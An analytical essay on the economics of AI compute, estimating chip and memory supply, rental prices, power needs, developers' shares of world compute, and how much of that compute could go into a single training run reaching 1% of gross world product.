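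*Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes three- to five-year contracts between memory makers and large AI and cloud companies. Where 70% of capacity is already committed, a new buyer can bid only for the remaining 30%, however much money it has. But the contracts should raise the elasticity over five years, because they make new factories less risky for memory makers, which have lost heavily in past gluts.

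The near-term supply of DRAM is less clear. Unnamed industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect leading manufacturers to cut DRAM shipments by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Counterpoint's figures show shipments still growing slightly, so a cut that large would be a sharp change.

Chip designers can also put less memory in each chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM could serve 50% more chips. But 8-layer stacks would cost 10% to 20% more per unit of memory in 2027, according to IT之家, and a chip with less memory is less useful for large models.

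The shortage also shows in rents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hourly prices had risen 30%. By October, rents for newer chips had risen far more, according to data from the firm Ornn that the investor Andreessen Horowitz published and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. The table shows these figures alongside the list prices of Nebius, a specialised cloud company, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

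| Nvidia chip | Market rent since January 2026 | Nebius before October ($ an hour) | Nebius from 1 October ($ an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | 3.85 | 4.50 |
| H200 | +160% | 4.50 | 5.40 |
| B200 | +120% | 7.15 | 8.50 |
| B300 | no figure | 7.85 | 9.50 |

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $190 million at $2 an hour costs about $260 million at the transaction price and $420 million at Nebius's price, so spending on a run can more than double while its compute stays the same.

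If the world's working AI chips used as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI's, they needed about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year and energy efficiency improves as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, power capacity will have to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching about 205 gigawatts at the end of 2028. That is more than two fifths of average US electricity consumption. OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

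A three-month training run costing 1% of GWP, or about $1.2 trillion, would need about 375 gigawatts of power, roughly three quarters of average US electricity consumption. This assumes OpenAI's 2025 price, when its reported $16 billion of cloud spending bought an average of about 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for a year. At that price, $1.2 trillion would pay for more than 90 gigawatts for a year, or about four times as much for three months. If chips cost more, the run would need less power, because the same money would buy fewer chips.

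### Manufacturing cost and sellers' margins

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 75% in its financial year to January 2025. At that margin, an H100 that sells for $30,000 costs Nvidia about $7,500 to make, including the margins of TSMC and the memory makers.

If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 50%, the chip would sell for $15,000 instead of $30,000. A server with eight chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. The cheaper chips would lower this by 28%, to about $305,000, so the same budget would buy 39% more servers.

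A price cut by Nvidia leads to more chips only if factories can make them. During a shortage, a lower price does not produce more wafers or memory, so cloud companies could buy the same chips for less and still rent them out at the full market price. The recent jump in memory prices has similarly moved part of the industry's profit from one supplier to another.

Some buyers avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon's data centre in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic's use, according to Epoch AI. Amazon still pays a manufacturer and needs the same scarce memory and packaging, so designing its own chips reduces the cost of compute more than it increases the supply.

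### What AI could automate

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could increase its own supply, which are writing better algorithms, designing better chips and helping to produce more chips. Better algorithms work on existing chips immediately, while better chip designs have to be manufactured first and greater production requires new fabs and machines. The two chip feedback loops could therefore continue even if progress in algorithms stalled, but they would start more slowly. Both differ from the economic feedback loop, in which AI only earns the money to pay for more compute.

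**Chip design.** AI can choose a chip's layout, write the code that describes its circuits and search for errors. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers dispute whether it works better than conventional software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in a future chip. These tools help with parts of the job, and engineers still set the goals and check the results.

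Full automation could shorten chip design projects, which now take two or three years. A new chip would still need about three months in the fab, then testing, and a serious error would add another three months. A better design would also improve only newly made chips. If the stock of chips triples in a year, at least two thirds of it is new by the end of that year. If investment only replaces the quarter of the stock that wears out each year, a design twice as good raises total compute by 25% in its first year.

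**Process research.** A fab's process is the sequence of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. Engineers improve it by trying different materials, temperatures and timings. AI can choose the trials and interpret the measurements, but the wafers take just as long to process. Suppose a trial takes three months, including one for planning and analysis. If AI did that work instantly, each production line could run six trials a year instead of four, a gain of 50%. Accurate simulations could speed up research further, as could running more trials in parallel if there were enough machines.

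Davidson's estimates combine both kinds of hardware research. Real spending on this research had recently grown by about 5% a year, and computation per dollar by about 25%. He thought that after the "wake-up", spending would grow by 17% a year and computation per dollar would eventually grow as much as 2.4-fold a year, though he expected that acceleration to take many years.

**Fab operation.** Automatic vehicles already carry wafers between machines in modern fabs, and manufacturers use machine learning to detect defects, predict breakdowns and schedule work. Better versions of these systems could raise the yield, the proportion of chips that work. An increase from 70% to 90% would give 29% more working chips from the same wafers. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so this gain could not be repeated. Fabs already run day and night, so replacing their operators would add few production hours.

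Robots could build fabs faster by working through the night, and AI could coordinate deliveries and inspections. TSMC partly blamed delays in Arizona on a shortage of skilled workers, which suggests labour can hold up a fab even when money is plentiful. If robots cut the time to construct the building from a year to four months, but installing and adjusting the machines still took a year, the project would take 16 months instead of 24, provided the machines arrived on time.

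The last step in automating chip production is to automate the lithography machine maker ASML, its suppliers and the companies that make their equipment. Until then, even fabs that are built faster will have to wait for lithography machines. Once AI can do this work, more chips can run more AI workers, which can build more machines and fabs. Expansion would still begin from the existing stock of precision equipment. The mirrors in lithography machines take time to polish and measure, whoever does the work, and the factories that polish them need specialised machines too.

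TSMC employs over 80,000 people and ASML over 40,000, so the industry would not need an enormous number of robots for this, and their skill matters more. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots are good enough to replace them. An inexperienced technician with expert instructions at every step might do much of the installation work in a fab. Training enough skilled staff would then take less time, but the delays for materials and machines would remain.

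### How fast automated industry could double

Davidson and Hadshar's next stage is factories run entirely by AI and robots, followed eventually by much faster production with nanotechnology. The most detailed calculation for automated factories is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 post that uses US government data on what 398 industries buy from each other, how much capital they need and how fast that capital wears out. It calculates the fastest growth possible if machines did all the work, the economy reinvested all its output and technology stopped improving.

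With only one product, the rule would be

> growth = (1 − inputs used up − wear) ÷ capital needed

where each item is in dollars per dollar of yearly output. If making $1 of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of equipment, and requires 65 cents of capital, the economy grows at a rate of 61% a year. That is also the result of the full calculation at present working hours with free labour. The full version requires every industry to receive enough of each input, so a shortage of steel slows the makers of machines, and a shortage of machines slows the makers of steel.

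The table starts from factories running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, and adds one obstacle at a time. The rates are continuously compounded, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Case | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 5 years |
| With the cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 11 months | 6 years |
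| With costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1 year | 7 years |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 8 years |
| With part of output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 14 years |

At Davidson's growth rate of 22% a year, the number of chips would take 21 years to grow a hundredfold. If automated chip production kept pace with the rest of this economy, that growth could take 8 to 14 years. The post also describes faster growth, with a doubling time of nine months after delays if every factory ran all 168 hours of the week, but it says some downtime is unavoidable.

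The rates are so high partly because this economy differs greatly from the present one. Machinery makes up 17% of its output instead of about 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%. Moving to such an economy would take several years. Data centres make up only 0.5% of its output, because the calculation assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. The calculation includes no training runs, because it assumes that the necessary AI already exists.

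Davidson and Hadshar and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimate a doubling time of about a year. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, since all the estimates assume full automation and the AI Frontiers estimate uses the same kind of industry data. The result mainly shows that present machines could reproduce themselves quickly if they needed no human labour, but it does not show when they will need none.

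### Tools, materials, energy and robots

The calculation accounts for delays by assuming that capital earns nothing until a project is finished. The average delay between spending money on a factory and finishing it is about half the construction time, because builders pay for materials gradually, so a fab that takes two years to build has an average delay of one year. If all construction had this delay, and all equipment had a delay of six months, the economy in the table's second row would grow at 0.54 a year and double in 1.3 years. Long lead times would therefore slow the growth of industry as a whole much less than one might expect.

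Specialized parts could slow chipmaking far more than a table of 398 industries suggests, because the table cannot represent a mirror that only one company knows how to make. If production of lithography machines could double only every three years, chip production would eventually grow at about the 22% a year Davidson assumed, even if steel and machinery doubled every year. Better processes could get more chips from each machine, but only up to a point. Jones and Tonetti call such a constraint a weak link. They also find that at individual tasks, machines' productivity has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automating a slow human step in chipmaking should gradually loosen the constraint.

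Metals are a smaller obstacle. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining will need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron mining about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Manufacturers could also switch to more plentiful materials, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

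Energy is a larger constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and at the growth rates in the table, the economy would reach that size within a few years. Coal is plentiful, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. The growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with electricity from solar panels and batteries at the costs forecast for 2030, and to 0.50 with nuclear power, before accounting for any delays. Industry would then double about every year and a half. These figures assume that factories can make panels, batteries or reactors as fast as they are needed, and that governments approve the sites.

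The weakest assumption concerns robots. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and lack the dexterity and intelligence for most physical jobs. The post assumes that mass production brings the cost down to $30,000. A robot that did $30 of work an hour, almost without stopping, would earn that back in about six weeks. A $200,000 robot working at half the speed of a person would take about a year and a half, which could still be profitable. If robots and the compute that replaces labour both cost ten times as much as assumed, the growth rate at emergency staffing falls to 0.46.

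Cost therefore matters less than whether robots can do the work. Both the post and AI Frontiers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make suitable machines fairly easy to build. This is plausible for moving boxes or assembling standard parts, which people can already do by controlling simple machines remotely. It is less certain for aligning optical parts or finding a fault in a vacuum chamber, which depend on touch and on experience that engineers have often not written down.

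It would also take time to build enough robots. If manufacturers made 100,000 capable robots in the first year and tripled production annually, they would have made more than 100 million in total by the end of the seventh year. The chip industry could get its robots much earlier, since it needs far fewer and could pay more for them. But its suppliers of power, metals and chemicals employ many more people, and they would also have to automate or hire more workers.

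Developing AI that can run this whole chain would itself require very large training runs. The first of those runs have to use chips from fabs that people built and equipped with machines ordered several years earlier. A sudden increase in spending during those years would mostly raise prices, so the compute available depends heavily on how much capacity chipmakers and power companies agree to build before AI has shown it can do the work.

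## How much of total compute goes into one training run

AI investment could reach several per cent of GWP even if no single training run comes near that level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes an aggressive scenario in which investors expect widespread automation soon. By 2030, the hardware for training all notable models costs $13 trillion, over 10% of GWP. Epoch AI considers this much investment plausible but unlikely. The largest single cluster in the scenario costs $1 trillion. If its owner spreads that cost evenly over four years and a run takes 100 days, the run costs about $70 billion, or 0.06% of today's GWP.

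A single training run costs much less than the world invests in compute because one developer has only part of that compute and uses only part of its share for the final run.

### The leading developers' part of the world's compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later estimates for five developers, in H100-equivalents. The last column shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

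| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Part of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

By these medians, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18% of the world total. That total is also uncertain, because it depends on how soon chips enter service after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If chips enter service one quarter after sale, the total is 16 million. If the delay is two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the two companies' share rises to 24%.

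Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this part could grow. Suppose the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. Their part then grows by a third each year:

> part after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two developers' combined share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If the two were equally large, each would then have about 40%, nearly four times OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. The five developers in the table start from 38%, so at the same growth rate they would have all of the world's compute in less than three and a half years.

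This result depends heavily on how much faster the two companies grow than the industry. If they outgrew it by 15% a year instead of 33%, their share would be 40% after five years. OpenAI's forecast suggests a smaller lead, since it implies that the company's power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

Google could become the largest user of AI compute without growing faster than its competitors, by shifting more of its existing compute to DeepMind. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but DeepMind probably used less than half of that. The rest served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Giving DeepMind all of Google's compute would multiply the lab's supply by about 2.5, but Google would lose its cloud income.

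The longer record shows no trend towards compute being concentrated in the largest training runs. Since 2010, the number of notable models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by 11% a year. In Epoch AI's median projection, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. But most of the record since 2010 comes from a period when a university or a small company could still afford a large run.

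### The final run's part of research compute

Denain and Wu compare three companies. The last column multiplies their percentages by the companies' research compute.

| Company and period | Research compute | Part used for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

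The OpenAI estimate rests on financial documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure and estimated that training and research compute together came to $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the costs over three years, that total would be $6 billion and the final runs would account for 8% of it. The documents' figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

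Epoch AI then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Those ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounted for about four fifths of the $480 million.

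Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for compute months before a release. They estimated each run's cost with the rental formula given earlier, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and, where it was undisclosed, the amount of computation.

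MiniMax's high figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's actual share may be lower than 12.3%, since its disclosure leaves out research on hardware it owns. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix, and the lower range makes that stage several times more expensive.

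All three figures measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Direct measurements exist for some open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, took 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop. Final training runs used 17.8% of those hours, and the largest single run used 12.6%. For an earlier generation of models, final runs used about half of the total.

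Morrison and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, but more than 91% at every stage after the model's basic training. The totals exclude 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic training data on another computer.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports an even lower share for Moshi, a voice model. Its final training took less than 4% of the project's compute, or 15% counting only the underlying language model. These projects are far smaller than a leading developer's. At $2 per GPU-hour, all the compute used for Olmo 3 would cost about $17 million, one three-hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

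### The largest run of 2026

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 70% goes to research and final runs take the same part as in 2024,

> $50 billion × 70% × 9.6% = $3.4 billion

which is about 0.003% of GWP.

The 70% research share is close to OpenAI's 74% in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's split between research and inference was roughly even in 2025. An even split lowers the result to $2.4 billion, close to the $2.5 billion used in earlier calculations. Other accounts suggest a higher research share. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. If all of that paid for compute, it was about two thirds of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services.

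According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. This research spending came to $5.93 billion in six months. If final training runs took the same 9.6% share of it as at OpenAI, Anthropic would spend about $1.1 billion a year on them.

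The $3.4 billion also covers every model OpenAI releases. If one run takes four fifths of it, as GPT-4.5's probably did, that run costs $2.7 billion. If instead research takes 50% to 70% of OpenAI's compute and one run takes 5% to 20% of research compute, the run costs between $1.3 billion and $7 billion, or 0.001% to 0.006% of GWP.

### From 0.003% to 1%

A training run costing 1% of GWP would take about 360 times the share of GWP that a $3.4 billion run takes. Growth in GWP raises the run's cost in dollars but not its share, so the other three factors must account for the whole increase. The table starts from $400 billion a year in world spending on compute, with equipment costs spread over four years. The dollar figures use today's GWP.

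| Case | World spending on compute (% of GWP) | Leader's part | Final run's part of the leader's compute | Cost of the run (% of GWP) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.33 | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.003 | $3.4 billion |
| Larger leader | 0.33 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.009 | $11 billion |
| Larger part for the run | 0.33 | 12.5% | 20% | 0.008 | $10 billion |
| More spending on compute | 5 | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.04 | $50 billion |
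| More spending and a larger leader | 5 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.13 | $160 billion |
| All three changes | 5 | 40% | 20% | 0.4 | $480 billion |
| All three, with still more spending | 12.5 | 40% | 20% | 1 | $1.2 trillion |

World spending has the most room to rise, but 12.5% of GWP is above Davidson's main ceiling of 10%. Spending that much would require AI to do a large part of paid work already, or investors to be sure that it soon would. The leading developer could plausibly have 40% of all compute by the early 2030s if the recent gap in growth rates continues and only two large developers remain.

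Putting 20% of the leader's compute into one run is harder. If research takes 50% to 70% of the company's total compute, the run would use 29% to 40% of its research compute. That is a larger share than any of the three companies put into all its final training runs combined.

### How long a run can last

A developer could use more compute in its final run by training for longer, but a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs last about 100 days, and treats nine months as an upper bound for a developer that wants the most performance for its money.

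A short calculation gives the same bound. Suppose the release date is fixed and the developer keeps the chips and algorithms it had at the start. If effective compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years yields effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when

> L = 1 ÷ g

With computation per dollar improving by 30% a year and algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, g is 1.36 and the best length for a training run is about nine months. If the developer's budget also triples every year, starting later allows a larger cluster, and the best length falls to five months. If the budget triples and algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, it falls to about 100 days.

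Developers can soften this limit by adding chips or changing methods during a run, or by continuing to train an older model. For this reason, *GATE* treats training as one continuous process. But when training compute quadruples every year, the last twelve months account for three quarters of the total, so earlier training adds little.

A 100-day run on half of a developer's chips uses 14% of a year's compute if the number of chips stays constant. If the developer's compute quadruples during the year and the run takes the last 100 days, the share rises to 21%. At constant capacity, using half of a year's compute for one run would require every chip for six months, leaving none for customers or experiments. A government might accept that in an emergency, but a company that depends on revenue could not.

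### Training or inference

Once AI does much of the world's paid work, developers earn their money from inference. In the earlier break-even example, a developer spent two thirds of its revenue on inference. If it spent the rest on research compute, research would make up a third of the developer's total compute, compared with half to two thirds today.

More training can reduce the inference that each task needs. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or use a large model's answers to train one that takes less compute to run. More inference can also make up for less training, because a weaker model can do harder tasks if it makes more attempts or reasons for longer. *GATE* cites evidence that a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a tenfold to hundredfold increase in inference compute.

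This range implies a best split between the two. Let m be 1 if tenfold more training replaces tenfold more inference, and 2 if it replaces a hundredfold more. Reducing inference by 1% then takes 1 ÷ m per cent more training. The developer should keep making this exchange until the extra training costs as much as it saves, which happens when

> spending on training = m × spending on inference

If the cost of experiments rises in proportion to the cost of the final run, "training" here means all research compute. Research then takes half of total compute when m is 1 and two thirds when m is 2. OpenAI and Anthropic are both near this range, although neither has explained how it chooses its split.

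Under this rule, a growing market for AI work raises spending on both training and inference. If m is 1, a hundredfold increase in use leads the developer to train with ten times as much compute. Each task then needs a tenth of the inference, so total inference also rises tenfold.

Developers can trade off training compute against inference compute, but a single technique can shift the balance by at most one or two orders of magnitude, and combining techniques rarely shifts it by more than a few. Beyond that, a hundredfold increase in use requires a hundred times more inference compute and gives no reason to train a larger model, unless the developer also wants the model to do harder work.

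Inference is also becoming more efficient for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so the same compute could do about 77% more agent work. A developer could use this gain to free chips for training, but Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than its compute could meet, so it has a strong reason to serve more customers instead.

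### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research also use inference, which developers count as research compute. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%, but no developer has published the current figure. It will probably keep growing. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that AI research done by AI is the core of the company's business plan.

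Automated researchers might waste less compute by choosing better experiments, but avoiding failures alone would save only a modest amount. Failed experiments took about 10% of Moshi's compute, so removing all of them would raise final training's share from 4% to about 4.4%.

The number of ideas could have a larger effect. If AI makes ideas easy to produce but each one still needs a test on thousands of chips, developers will want more compute for experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. It is also unclear whether larger final runs need larger experiments.

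### Better algorithms

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. A developer could then match the ability of 2026's $3.4 billion run for about $220 million two years later. This helps followers most, because they aim for a level that somebody has already reached.

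A leader may spend as much on a run after algorithms improve as it did before. Under *GATE*'s logarithmic rule, spending 1% more on a run automates the same amount of extra work however efficient the algorithms are. The most profitable run in the earlier example would still cost $160 billion, but it would produce a more capable model. Better algorithms would reduce the leader's spending only if customers had little use for more capable models.

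Some algorithmic progress may help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining had become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models. If the large runs use 1,000 times as much compute as the small ones, a year of such progress would make 1% more compute worth about 1.07% more effective compute, and the most profitable run in *GATE*'s formula would grow by about 7%. That is small compared with budgets that triple every year. Such progress could also lower the final run's share of compute, because developers would have to test new methods in larger and more expensive experiments.

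### Whether the final run's part will rise or fall

The share of compute that goes into one training run would probably rise if developers came to agree on how to build good models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that work. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai fits it less well, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

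Anthropic's accounts also show that a developer can serve far more customers without reducing research's share of compute. The share of Anthropic's compute used for training, research and internal purposes rose from at least 51% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later, while revenue rose 14-fold. If final runs use a constant share of research compute, a rise like this increases their share of the company's total compute.

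At OpenAI, by contrast, research fell from about three quarters of compute to about half in 2025. The growth of reinforcement learning may further reduce the final run's share. After the shared training stages, the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model needed 17 times as much energy as the ordinary version, and 87% of that energy went on generating attempted answers, which is the same kind of work as inference. A bigger reinforcement-learning stage makes the final run larger, but for Olmo 3, experiments took more than nine tenths of the compute for that stage. Frequent releases also reduce each final run's share, because they divide the compute for final runs among more models unless several versions share one pretraining run.

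The share of a leading developer's compute that goes into its final training run seems more likely to fall than to rise over the next few years. Measurements of whole projects support this, and new training stages and automated researchers both add work outside the final run. The evidence is weak for leading developers because no company has published this share for two successive years. Runs could still grow even if the share fell. If world spending on compute reached 5% of gross world product, the leader held 40% of all compute, and the share going into its final run halved, that run would still cost about $80 billion.
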